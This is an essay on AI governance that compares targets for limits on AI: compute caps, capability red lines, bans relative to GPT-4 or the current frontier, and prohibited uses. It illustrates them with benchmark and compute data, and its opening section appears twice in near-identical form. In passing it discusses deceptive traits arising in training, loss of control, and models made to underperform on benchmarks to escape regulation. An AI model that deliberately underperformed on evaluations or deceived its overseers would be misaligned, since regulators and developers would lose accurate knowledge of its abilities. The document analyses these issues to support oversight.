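# What Should a Limit on AI Apply To? Superintelligence Bans, Capability Red Lines, Compute Caps and Prohibited Uses

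## What a limit on AI can apply to, and three tests for choosing

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that learn from data to do tasks such as writing text, producing software or recognising faces. Over the past few years, legislators, researchers, campaigners and some AI companies have proposed limits on them. Their worries include AI helping terrorists obtain biological weapons, attacking critical infrastructure and, more speculatively, escaping human control.

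People who share all of these worries can still write very different rules, because they may choose a different target of restraint, the thing a rule limits. Some would cap the computing power that goes into a system. Others would forbid an activity, such as using AI to design better AI, or outlaw a whole class of system, such as superintelligence (AI that exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks). Others would ban only particular uses. A rule with a badly chosen target can miss the system people feared and restrict many harmless ones.

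### From chips to harm

To build a leading AI system, a developer buys or rents thousands of specialised chips, houses them in data centres and collects an enormous amount of data, much of it text from the internet. During training, the chips process the data and gradually adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the data well. Further training rewards the model for good answers and finished tasks. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in all of its training, written as a power of ten. For example, 10^26 operations is a one followed by 26 zeros.

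The result is a file of numbers with abilities that nobody wrote in by hand. The abilities of the most advanced models are hard to predict before training and may stay unknown for a while after it, a difficulty that runs through LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from a legal research institute. ("Frontier model" means a model at or near the highest general capability of its time.)

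Before the public sees the model, the company's own staff test it and use it to write code and help develop the next model. The company may then release it as a paid online service, where it can filter requests and cut off customers, or publish the weights, which anyone can copy. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that small teams can cheaply strip the safeguards from a published model. Outsiders use the system, for good or bad purposes, only after its release.

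Bernardi and colleagues trace the chain from the use of an AI system to an initial harm and then to its wider impact. In their example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write spear-phishing emails, which are designed to trick a particular person into giving up access. The criminal breaks into an arms manufacturer's systems and sells the information there to a state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses.

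Some harms can occur without most of these steps. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people can lose control of an AI system without there being a "user". Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, expect that dangerous properties such as deceptiveness, if they arise, will do so during training. They also describe problems that start inside the company, such as a developer using a powerful model to make money on the financial markets, or protecting an algorithm so poorly that a foreign adversary steals it.

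Each target of restraint has its place on this chain.

| Step | What happens | Targets of restraint at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data | A developer assembles computing capacity and data | Cap on computing capacity |
| Training | Chips adjust the model's weights | Cap on training compute; compute threshold that brings legal duties |
| Model and capabilities | The developer finds out what the model can do | Capability red line; ban on superintelligence; limit on anything beyond a named model or the current best |
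| Internal use | Staff run the model inside the company | Limit on AI that builds AI |
| Release | Customers or the public get access | Capability red line, as a condition of release |
| Particular use | Somebody applies the system to a purpose | Prohibited use |

The limit on AI that builds AI fits the table least well, because a company uses one model internally to train the next.

Steps near the top of the table involve few actors and physical goods, which is much of the attraction of regulating computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends it as a good target wherever governments have reason to regulate inputs. But a limit placed so early restricts good uses along with bad ones. Limits on capabilities have the same problem. Bernardi and colleagues write that taking virology out of a model might hinder a bioterrorist, but might also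 hinder students and scientists who fight disease. A ban on a particular use would not hinder the students, but it does nothing about harm that no user causes. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that users can rarely detect a dangerous trait that a model acquired in training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the developer as a company, for instance any firm that spends more than $1 billion a year on broadly capable AI. Such a rule covers careless security and secret internal projects, which no description of a model would capture. But it determines only which companies answer to a regulator, not what they are forbidden to do, so setting a limit still requires choosing from the right-hand column.

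### A ban, a pause and a trigger

A rule also needs a consequence, and three kinds are often confused. A ban forbids the target with no end date. A temporary pause forbids it until a set date or until a condition is met. A trigger imposes duties on a developer whose system crosses the line, such as testing the model or reporting to the government, and the developer may continue after meeting them.

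The three are easy to confuse because they can all use the same measure. The US executive order of October 2023, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) summarises it, required companies with models above 10^26 operations to notify the government, have testers attack the model to expose its faults, and secure the weights. Any company was still allowed to exceed that threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that states prohibit every training run above a compute threshold, restrict research that would make the threshold less effective, and track chip production. People could keep running existing systems, which the paper does not consider catastrophically dangerous. If catastrophically dangerous systems appeared, governments would also have to monitor their operation, down to small clusters of chips. Knowing that a law has a compute threshold therefore tells a reader almost nothing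 about how strict the law is.

The word "pause" is no clearer. In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI. The participants all thought the technology dangerous but could not agree on what "pause" meant, according to *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the debate. One ambiguity is how long a pause would last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) distinguishes a short pause, which the United States could begin alone because most frontier development happens there, from a long-term worldwide moratorium. Governments would lift the moratorium only once they had "justified confidence" that advanced AI development would not cause a catastrophe. That confidence may never come, in which case the moratorium would be a ban in practice.

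*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) explains that most proposed international limits are meant to be temporary, because broad restrictions give up the benefits of AI along with the risks. It also points out that models would keep improving under a compute limit, even one set below the amounts in common use, because developers would keep finding better data and algorithms, so a compute limit is not equivalent to a pause.

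### Definable, verifiable, resistant to gaming

Whatever the consequence, a target has to survive contact with officials, rivals and clever engineers. Three tests cover most of what can go wrong.

A target is definable if two competent officials, working separately, would classify the same system the same way, and could do so before anyone builds it. Lawyers have long insisted on consistent classification. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, traces this requirement to the European principle of legal certainty and the American vagueness doctrine, under which a law fails if people of common intelligence must guess at its meaning. He adds that officials should be able to apply a definition with little effort, using information they typically have. He thinks the term "AI" itself fails because it is far too broad and too vague. An unwritten standard fails even more clearly.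 ARI (2026), an advocacy group, claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, developers cannot know in advance whether their models will pass.

Inputs and abilities differ on the second half of the test, which is whether a system can be classified before it exists. LawAI notes that a developer can estimate training compute before a run begins but can generally measure capabilities only afterwards. A capability rule can therefore govern release quite well, but it is awkward for forbidding development. Schuett is more optimistic about capabilities and rates them as precise, but his main example is the ability to manipulate physical objects, which a system either has or lacks. He doubts that any definition of human-level general intelligence would be precise enough, and suggests that lawmakers instead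 name narrower abilities that could lead to it, such as an agent's ability to improve itself repeatedly.

A target is verifiable if an outsider can check compliance. How hard that is depends on the outsider. A national regulator can demand documents, question staff and punish lies. A rival state has few of these powers and must plan for a government that is trying to deceive it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this harder case into two tasks: checking that the computers a state has declared are doing what it claims, and checking that it has no undeclared ones. Inspectors must do both without taking the other side's models, data or code, because otherwise no state would let them in.

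Limits on physical things are the easiest to verify. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that inspectors with access could start visiting data centres and counting chips at once, while most other methods would need years of research. Rules about what a model can do are harder to check, because inspectors need a good test and must be sure that they are testing the right model and that neither side can steal from the other during the test. Baker and colleagues warn that even if a state proved beyond doubt that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, it might still need a separate analysis to learn whether that number has anything to do with the danger.

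A target is resistant to gaming if a developer would find it hard to stay dangerous while falling outside the rule. With a limit on large training runs, a state might spread one run over many small data centres, so Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors may have to watch even fairly small sites. A company could take the less drastic step of arguing that the computing it spent on generating artificial training data does not count towards the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan list this among several unsettled questions in the definition of training compute. Strict duties tied to compute would give developers a strong incentive to adapt to the threshold, according to *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. LawAI cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

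Companies can also evade limits on capability by not looking for dangerous properties. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if discovering such a property brings a developer under the law, the developer has reason not to investigate. This seems to me the most serious of the gaming problems, because it also deprives governments of the evidence they would need to write better rules.

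## What a limit on AI can apply to, and three tests for choosing

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that learn from data to carry out tasks such as writing text, producing software or recognising faces. In recent years, legislators, researchers, campaigners and some AI companies have proposed limits on these systems. Their worries include AI that helps terrorists obtain biological weapons, AI that attacks critical infrastructure and, more speculatively, AI that escapes human control.

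People who share all of these worries can still write very different rules, because they may choose different targets of restraint (the things their rules limit). Some would cap the computing power that goes into a system. Others would forbid an activity, such as using AI to design better AI, or outlaw a whole class of system, such as superintelligence (AI that exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks). Others would ban only particular uses. A badly chosen target can miss the system people fear and restrict many harmless ones.

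### From chips to harm

To build a leading AI system, a developer buys or rents thousands of specialised chips, houses them in data centres and collects an enormous body of data, much of it text from the internet. During training, the chips process this data and gradually adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the data well. Further training rewards the model for good answers and finished tasks. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations across all of this training, usually written as a power of ten such as 10^26, which is a one followed by 26 zeros.

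The result is a file of numbers with abilities that nobody wrote in by hand. The abilities of the most advanced models are hard to predict before training and may stay unknown for a while after it, a difficulty that runs through LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from a legal research institute. ("Frontier model" means a model at or near the highest general capability of its time.)

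Before release, the company's own staff test the model, use it to write code and put it to work on the next model. The company can then release it as a paid online service, where it can filter requests and cut off customers, or publish the weights, which anyone can copy. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that small teams can cheaply strip the safeguards from a published model. Outsiders start using the system, for good or bad purposes, only after release.

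Bernardi and colleagues follow the chain past use to an initial harm and then to its wider impact. In their example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write spear-phishing emails, messages that trick a particular person into giving up access. The criminal then gets into an arms manufacturer's systems and sells sensitive files to a state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses.

Some harms skip most of these steps. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that there may be no "user" when people lose control of an AI system. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) expect that dangerous properties such as deceptiveness, if they arise, will do so during training. They also describe problems that start inside the company, such as a developer using a powerful model to make money on the financial markets, or protecting an algorithm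 so poorly that a foreign adversary steals it.

Each target of restraint has its place on this chain.

| Step | What happens | Targets of restraint at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data | A developer assembles computing capacity and data | Cap on computing capacity |
| Training | Chips adjust the model's weights | Cap on training compute; compute threshold that brings legal duties |
| Model and capabilities | The developer finds out what the model can do | Capability red line; ban on superintelligence; limit on anything beyond a named model or the current best |
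| Internal use | Staff run the model inside the company | Limit on AI that builds AI |
| Release | Customers or the public get access | Capability red line, as a condition of release |
| Particular use | Somebody applies the system to a purpose | Prohibited use |

The limit on AI that builds AI is the hardest to place in the table, because a company uses one model internally to train the next.

Steps near the top of the table involve physical goods and few actors. This is much of why computing power is an attractive thing to limit, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends it as a good lever wherever governments have reason to regulate inputs. But a limit placed that early restricts good uses along with bad ones, and so can a limit on capabilities. Removing virology from a model might hinder a bioterrorist, Bernardi and colleagues write, but it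 might also hinder students and the scientists who fight disease. A ban on a particular use would not hinder the students, but it does nothing about harm that no user causes. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that users can rarely detect a dangerous trait that a model acquired in training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the developer as a company, for instance any firm that spends more than $1 billion a year on research into broadly capable AI. Such a rule covers careless security and secret internal projects, which no description of a model would capture. It determines which firms answer to a regulator but doesn't specify what they may not do, so someone still has to choose a limit from the right-hand column.

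### A ban, a pause and a trigger

A rule also needs a consequence, and people often confuse three kinds. A ban forbids the target with no end date. A temporary pause forbids it until a set date or until a condition is met. A trigger imposes duties on the developer when a system crosses the line, such as testing the model or reporting to the government, and allows the developer to continue after meeting them.

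The three are easy to confuse because they can all use the same measure. The US executive order of October 2023, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) summarises it, required companies with models above 10^26 operations to notify the government, have testers attack the model to expose its faults, and secure the weights. Any company was allowed to cross that threshold. Under the proposal in *The Closing Window* (2026), states would prohibit every training run above a compute threshold, restrict research that would make the threshold less effective, and track chip production. People could go on running existing systems, which the paper does not consider catastrophically dangerous. If catastrophically dangerous systems appeared, governments would also have to monitor their operation, down to small clusters of chips. Knowing that a law has a compute threshold therefore tells a reader almost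 nothing about how strict the law is.

"Pause" is no clearer. In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI among people who all thought the technology dangerous. They could not agree on what the word meant, according to *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the debate. Part of the ambiguity is duration. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) distinguishes a short pause, which the United States could begin alone because most frontier development happens there, from a long-term worldwide moratorium. Governments would lift the moratorium only with "justified confidence" that advanced AI development will not cause a catastrophe. That confidence may never come, in which case the moratorium would be a ban in practice.

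*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) explains that most proposed international limits are meant to end eventually, because broad restrictions lose AI's benefits as well as reducing its risks. It adds that models would keep improving under a compute limit, even one below the amounts in common use, because developers would keep finding better data and algorithms. A compute limit is therefore different from a pause.

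### Definable, verifiable, resistant to gaming

Whatever the consequence, a target has to survive contact with officials, rivals and clever engineers. Three tests cover most of what can go wrong.

A target is definable if two competent officials, working separately, would classify the same system the same way, and could do so before anyone builds it. Lawyers have long insisted on such consistency. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, traces this requirement to the European principle of legal certainty and the American vagueness doctrine, under which a law is invalid if people of common intelligence must guess at its meaning. He adds that officials should be able to apply a definition with little effort, using information they typically have. He considers the term "AI" far too broad and vague to qualify. An unwritten standard is even less definable. ARI (2026), an advocacy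 group, claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, developers cannot know in advance whether their models will pass.

The second half of the test is whether a system can be classified before it exists, and inputs do better on it than abilities. LawAI notes that a developer can estimate training compute before a run begins but can generally measure capabilities only afterwards. A capability rule can therefore govern release but is poorly suited to forbidding development. Schuett is more optimistic and rates capabilities as precise, but his main example is the ability to manipulate physical objects, which a system either has or lacks. He doubts that any definition of human-level general intelligence would be precise enough, and suggests that lawmakers instead name narrower abilities that could lead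 to it, such as an agent's ability to improve itself repeatedly.

A target is verifiable if an outsider can check compliance. This is easier for a national regulator, which can demand documents, question staff and punish lies, than for a rival state, which has few of these powers and must reckon with a government that is trying to deceive it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers the harder case and divides it into two tasks: checking that the computers a state has declared are doing what it claims, and checking that it has no undeclared ones. Inspectors would have to do both without exposing the other side's models, data or code.

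Limits on physical things are the easiest to verify. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, given access, while most other methods would need years of research. Checking a rule about what a model can do is harder, because inspectors have to be sure that they are testing the right model, that neither side can steal from the other during the test, and that the test is a good one. Baker and colleagues warn that even if a state established beyond doubt that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, it might still need a separate analysis to learn whether that number has much to do with the danger.

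A target is resistant to gaming if it is hard or expensive for a developer to stay dangerous while falling outside the rule. With a limit on large training runs, a state might spread one run over many small data centres, which is why Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors may have to watch even fairly small sites. A company has less drastic options, such as arguing that the computing it spent on generating artificial training data does not count towards the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan list this among several unresolved questions in the definition of training compute. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in *Regulating the AI Frontier* that strict duties tied to compute would give developers a strong incentive to adapt to the threshold. LawAI cites Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

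Developers can also evade limits on capability by not looking for dangerous properties. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if discovering such a property is what brings a developer under the law, the developer has reason not to investigate. This may be the worst of the gaming problems, because it also deprives governments of evidence they would need to write better rules.

The tests conflict to some degree. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules with broad principles such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. A precise number is easy to define, but it is also easy to sidestep because everyone knows exactly where it is.

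### Over-coverage and under-coverage

A rule over-covers when it catches systems that its purpose gives no reason to catch, and under-covers when it misses systems it should catch. Both errors are hard to avoid because nobody can measure danger directly, so lawmakers use a proxy that is easy to measure, usually training compute. LawAI describes compute as a proxy for a proxy, since it stands in for capability, which stands in for risk. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) would use compute only as a first filter, for much the same reason.

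Moving the line cannot eliminate both over-coverage and under-coverage unless the proxy perfectly separates the dangerous systems from the rest. Let d be a system's true level of danger and x its proxy reading. Lawmakers want to cover systems with d above some level D, but the rule they can apply covers those with x above a line t. Over-coverage is the set of systems with x above t and d at or below D. Under-coverage is the set with x at or below t and d above D. Raising t can only shrink the first set and enlarge the second, and lowering t does the reverse.

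To do better, lawmakers need a better proxy or a second one. If they add a second, coverage depends on whether a model must meet both criteria or just one. One draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* with comparable expected performance, so it included strong models that took little compute. The final text covered models that took more than 10^26 operations *and* more than $100 million to train, so it exempted cheaper models but also strong ones trained with less compute.

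A fixed compute threshold also becomes less accurate over time, in both directions. Falling hardware costs put 10^26 operations within reach of more ordinary developers, while better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with fewer operations. The second effect has already appeared with OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047.

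### Five test cases

Five cases, some of them particular models and some of them types, put strain on the targets in different places.

- GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, is a leading general-purpose model of September 2026, the sort of system that most people have in mind when they propose a limit.
- GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, is strong but probably took less training compute than its predecessor, so a compute line could catch the weaker of the two and miss the stronger.
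- A small model distilled from a leading one, meaning that its developer trained it on the stronger model's outputs, can pick up much of the stronger model's ability for far less compute.
- A narrow biological design model can do little outside biology and may still be dangerous there, which is why the 2023 US order set a line for models trained mainly on biological sequence data at 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than its general one.
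- Many AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, may act together during a company's own tests and do damage before any release, even if each agent runs on a model too small for any rule to notice.

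## Limits defined by comparison with a named model or with the current best

A model-relative definition covers every system better than one named model. The best-known example is in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a Future of Life Institute open letter dated 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. A frontier-relative definition covers systems near or beyond the best current models, so the limit moves as those models improve.

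### The 2023 letter

The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, to ensure that any system following them was safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Other AI research could continue, and they wanted more of it to go into making existing systems accurate, safe and easier to interpret.

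According to the news site The Decoder, the letter's signers included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus, and three people from Google's sister company DeepMind. The letter has since collected 31,810 signatures.

No pause followed, and no government imposed a moratorium. Google released Gemini Ultra the same year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts its training compute at about 5 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the usual estimate for GPT-4. Musk founded a new AI company, xAI, within months of signing, and its 2025 model, Grok 3, was trained with roughly 17 times GPT-4's compute.

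Even a willing lab would have found the request hard to follow, because nobody had defined "more powerful". The letter's wording supports two readings. It warns of "ever-larger" models and approvingly quotes an OpenAI statement about limiting the growth of training compute, which suggests the measure was size. It also warns of "emergent capabilities", meaning abilities that appear unplanned as models grow, which suggests the measure was what a model can do. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, acknowledges that there is no single objective measure of long-term improvement.

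### Which systems are more powerful than GPT-4?

Epoch AI publishes a composite score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests). The original GPT-4 scores about 126. In February 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus became the first model to pass it, by about a point, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 166, according to *Jaeho Lee*, Epoch AI's page of that researcher's work.

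On this index, nobody released a more powerful system than GPT-4 in the six months after March 2023, or for some months after that. An observer who watched only public releases would have concluded that the labs had fully complied with the letter, even though they were training the next generation of models.

Training compute gives different answers. The table below uses Epoch's estimates, some of which Epoch itself labels speculative, including the one for GPT-5.

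| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Index score | Exceeds GPT-4 by compute? | Exceeds GPT-4 by index? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original version) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 140 | No | Yes |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 | Yes | Yes |
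| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 138 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | No | Yes |

DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 came out within a month of each other and score nearly the same, although Grok 3 used about a hundred times as much compute. If "more powerful" means using more compute, the pause would have applied to Grok 3 but not to DeepSeek-R1. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 22 points above GPT-4 and would also have been exempt.

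The index also leaves some comparisons unclear. Epoch scores two versions of GPT-4, and the one from June 2023 is four points below the original, at about 122. Google's Gemma 2 27B, a small model that took a tenth of GPT-4's compute, falls between them, so whether it is more powerful than GPT-4 depends on which version the rule refers to. Epoch's uncertainty range for the original version runs from about 121 to 134, so Claude 3 Opus did not clearly beat it statistically. A regulator who required a model to score above that range would have waited until around September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-preview scored 136.

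The signatories wanted to stop training, but before a run a developer can estimate only compute, and a limit based on compute would not cover DeepSeek-R1. Epoch scores a model only when it has results on at least four benchmarks, so it cannot score one before training. Outsiders also have difficulty checking compute. Epoch's table has no compute estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 or for any of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models.

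### The current best as the reference

Two texts from 2024 use the leading models of the day as the reference. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64), as reproduced in the online collection *AI Act Documents*, defines these as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models of that type. The Act also presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. The European Commission can designate a model as equivalent on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

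The other text is a set of voluntary commitments that 16 AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The companies, from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe, promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their frontier models. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (ETO AGORA, 2024) defines "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that perform many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

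The two definitions are nearly identical, but the Seoul wording says "present" where the other says "recorded". The Seoul wording is wider in principle because a model can have an ability that nobody has measured, though it is hard to see how a company would apply it to an ability it did not know about. Both definitions leave out a narrow biological design model, however dangerous, because it is not general-purpose.

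Neither text settles how many models count as the most advanced. In September 2026 Epoch scored GPT-6 Astra at 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Only Astra qualifies if a model has to match the best, but all three do if being within four points is enough. The order also changes with the subject. Astra leads in mathematics, but it scores 164 on software engineering and Fable 5.1 scores 167. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a commentary on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, concludes that the Commission keeps broad leeway to decide whether a model matches the most advanced ones. The criteria are qualitative, and a company that contests its classification has to supply the evidence.

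Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, tried to make Article 3(64) measurable. They did the study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and it does not represent the Commission's position. They collected benchmark results for more than 30 models and used principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted combination of scores that best accounts for the differences between models. Their worked example uses four benchmarks. The formula multiplies a model's result on each one by a weight, adds up the four products and subtracts 5.25. The weights are:

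| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond | Hard science questions | 3.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 2.60 |
| MATH-level-5 | Competition mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 1.98 |

Each benchmark result is entered as a fraction between 0 and 1. The regulator then picks a model it considers borderline and uses that model's score as the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example, which gives a threshold of 0.99. To reduce costs, they would first exempt any model that scores poorly on one of the cheaper tests, for instance below 65% on MMLU-Pro.

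A hypothetical model that gets 72%, 50%, 50% and 90% on the four tests has an overall score of 1.19, so the rule covers it. If the developer makes the model do ten percentage points worse on GPQA-diamond, the overall score drops to 0.86 and the model is exempt. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect companies to hesitate before doing this, because a poor result on a well-known benchmark makes a product look bad. They also propose using the regulator's own result if it is substantially better than the company's and was obtained with the same method. These safeguards seem reasonable for question-and-answer tests, where the procedure can be specified in detail, but Hobbhahn and colleagues admit that a company could more easily make a model underperform on tests of AI agents.

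The formula measures how far a model is from the border, but the main decision is which model to use as the border. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that decision to the enforcement authority as a matter of law, policy and risk. They recommend revising the threshold and the benchmarks every six months, so Article 3(64) would work as a model-relative rule with a new named model after each revision.

### How many models each line would cover

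Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would be above fixed compute thresholds by the end of 2028, and how many would be close to the largest training run. They started from the AI industry's total future computing power, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go into training released models before 2027 and 30% from 2027, and divided this among models of different sizes in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023. They then ran the calculation 1,000 times with varied assumptions. The table gives the median result, with the range containing 90% of results in brackets.

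| Year | All models so far above 10^25 | All models so far above 10^26 | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two counts are running totals, while the last includes only models released in a single year, so 165 and 15 are not directly comparable. Going by the medians, about 48 new models would pass 10^25 in 2028, and that is the fairer figure to compare with 15. Over the four years, around 60 models would at some point have been within a factor of ten of the largest run.

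The last column is steady largely because of how Kumar and Manning built the forecast. They assume that about 90% of training compute always goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and that the largest model takes a similar share of the total each year. Under those assumptions, the number of models near the top barely depends on how much computing power the industry has. The actual counts for 2020 to 2023, which were 7, 19, 16 and 11, give the assumptions some support. But their figure for 2024 is 31. In that year the largest model in their data, GPT-4o, took slightly less compute than Gemini Ultra had the year before. When the largest run stops growing, other developers catch up, and a limit that moves with the largest run covers more of them.

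Kumar and Manning tested the method by "predicting" 2020 to 2023, and all the real figures fell within the predicted ranges. The test is weaker than it sounds because they had fitted the method to data from those same years. Their database also contains only notable models, so the medians are probably too low.

A limit set relative to the largest training run can also miss the most capable model. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 operations to train. GPT-5 came out a month later with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 and a higher index score, 150 against 147. A rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest run would have included GPT-5 by a small margin, but one with a factor of three would have exempted it, even though it was then the best model on the index.

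### Fixed and moving reference points

A fixed reference model goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on Epoch's index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. If in 2023 a government had banned models more capable than GPT-4, and left the ban unchanged while other countries carried on, it would by now forbid software that people can run at home. Google's Gemma 3 27B, from March 2025, took about a tenth of GPT-4's compute and scores 131 on Epoch's index. A trigger set at GPT-4's level would impose duties on hundreds of developers and modifiers whose models nobody considers especially dangerous.

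A moving reference avoids this, but models drop out of coverage as others overtake them. Suppose a rule covers every model within g points of the best score, and the best score rises by r points a year. A model that leads at release stays covered for g/r years. If g is 8 and r is 15, that is a little over six months. The model is just as capable when it becomes exempt as it was at release, so any help it could give someone making a weapon is still available.

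Kumar and Manning think the choice depends on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute amount of compute or from its position relative to the frontier. The second view has some merit because people have little experience with the newest models, whereas months of public use reveal the faults of older ones and give defenders time to prepare. Extra testing of the newest models makes sense if the worry is unforeseen problems. It makes much less sense if the worry is a specific ability, such as designing a pathogen, because that ability doesn't become safer when a competitor releases a stronger model.

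A moving line also makes it harder for developers to plan. The Decoder reports that the lead on Epoch's index has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and that the median leader held it for about seven weeks. A company that starts training a model today cannot tell where the line will be when it finishes, and a competitor's release in the meantime could exempt the company's model. Anthropic's 14-day wait for models that advance the frontier depends on the same kind of comparison.

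The effect on incentives depends on the consequence attached to the rule. If reaching the frontier triggers extra duties, a developer that stays just behind the leaders gets most of the capability and none of those duties. Under a ban on exceeding the current best, nobody could legally advance the frontier, so the limit would stay fixed at the best model that existed when the ban began. Under a ban on being *at* the frontier, removing the leading models would make the next-best models the most advanced, and the ban would then apply to them too.

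### Fast followers and open weights

Fast followers make both kinds of rule harder to sustain, especially when they publish their weights. The latest general estimate on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page is from May 2026. For each day from January to late May, Epoch compared the best open-weight model with the most recent leading model it had plausibly matched. The average lag was four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The lag was six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the leading model. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, with a 90% range of 7 to 11.

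The true lag is probably longer. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise more heavily for the public ones. It also notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the true lag is almost twice what public benchmarks suggest. For hacking skills, Epoch reported a lag of six to seven months in October 2026.

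The best open-weight models trail the frontier by 8 points on average, so a rule that covers models within 8 points of the frontier would put them right at its threshold. A slightly narrower band would exempt them, even though their safeguards are the easiest to remove and their developers cannot withdraw the models. A wider band would cover them for a few months, until the leaders moved ahead.

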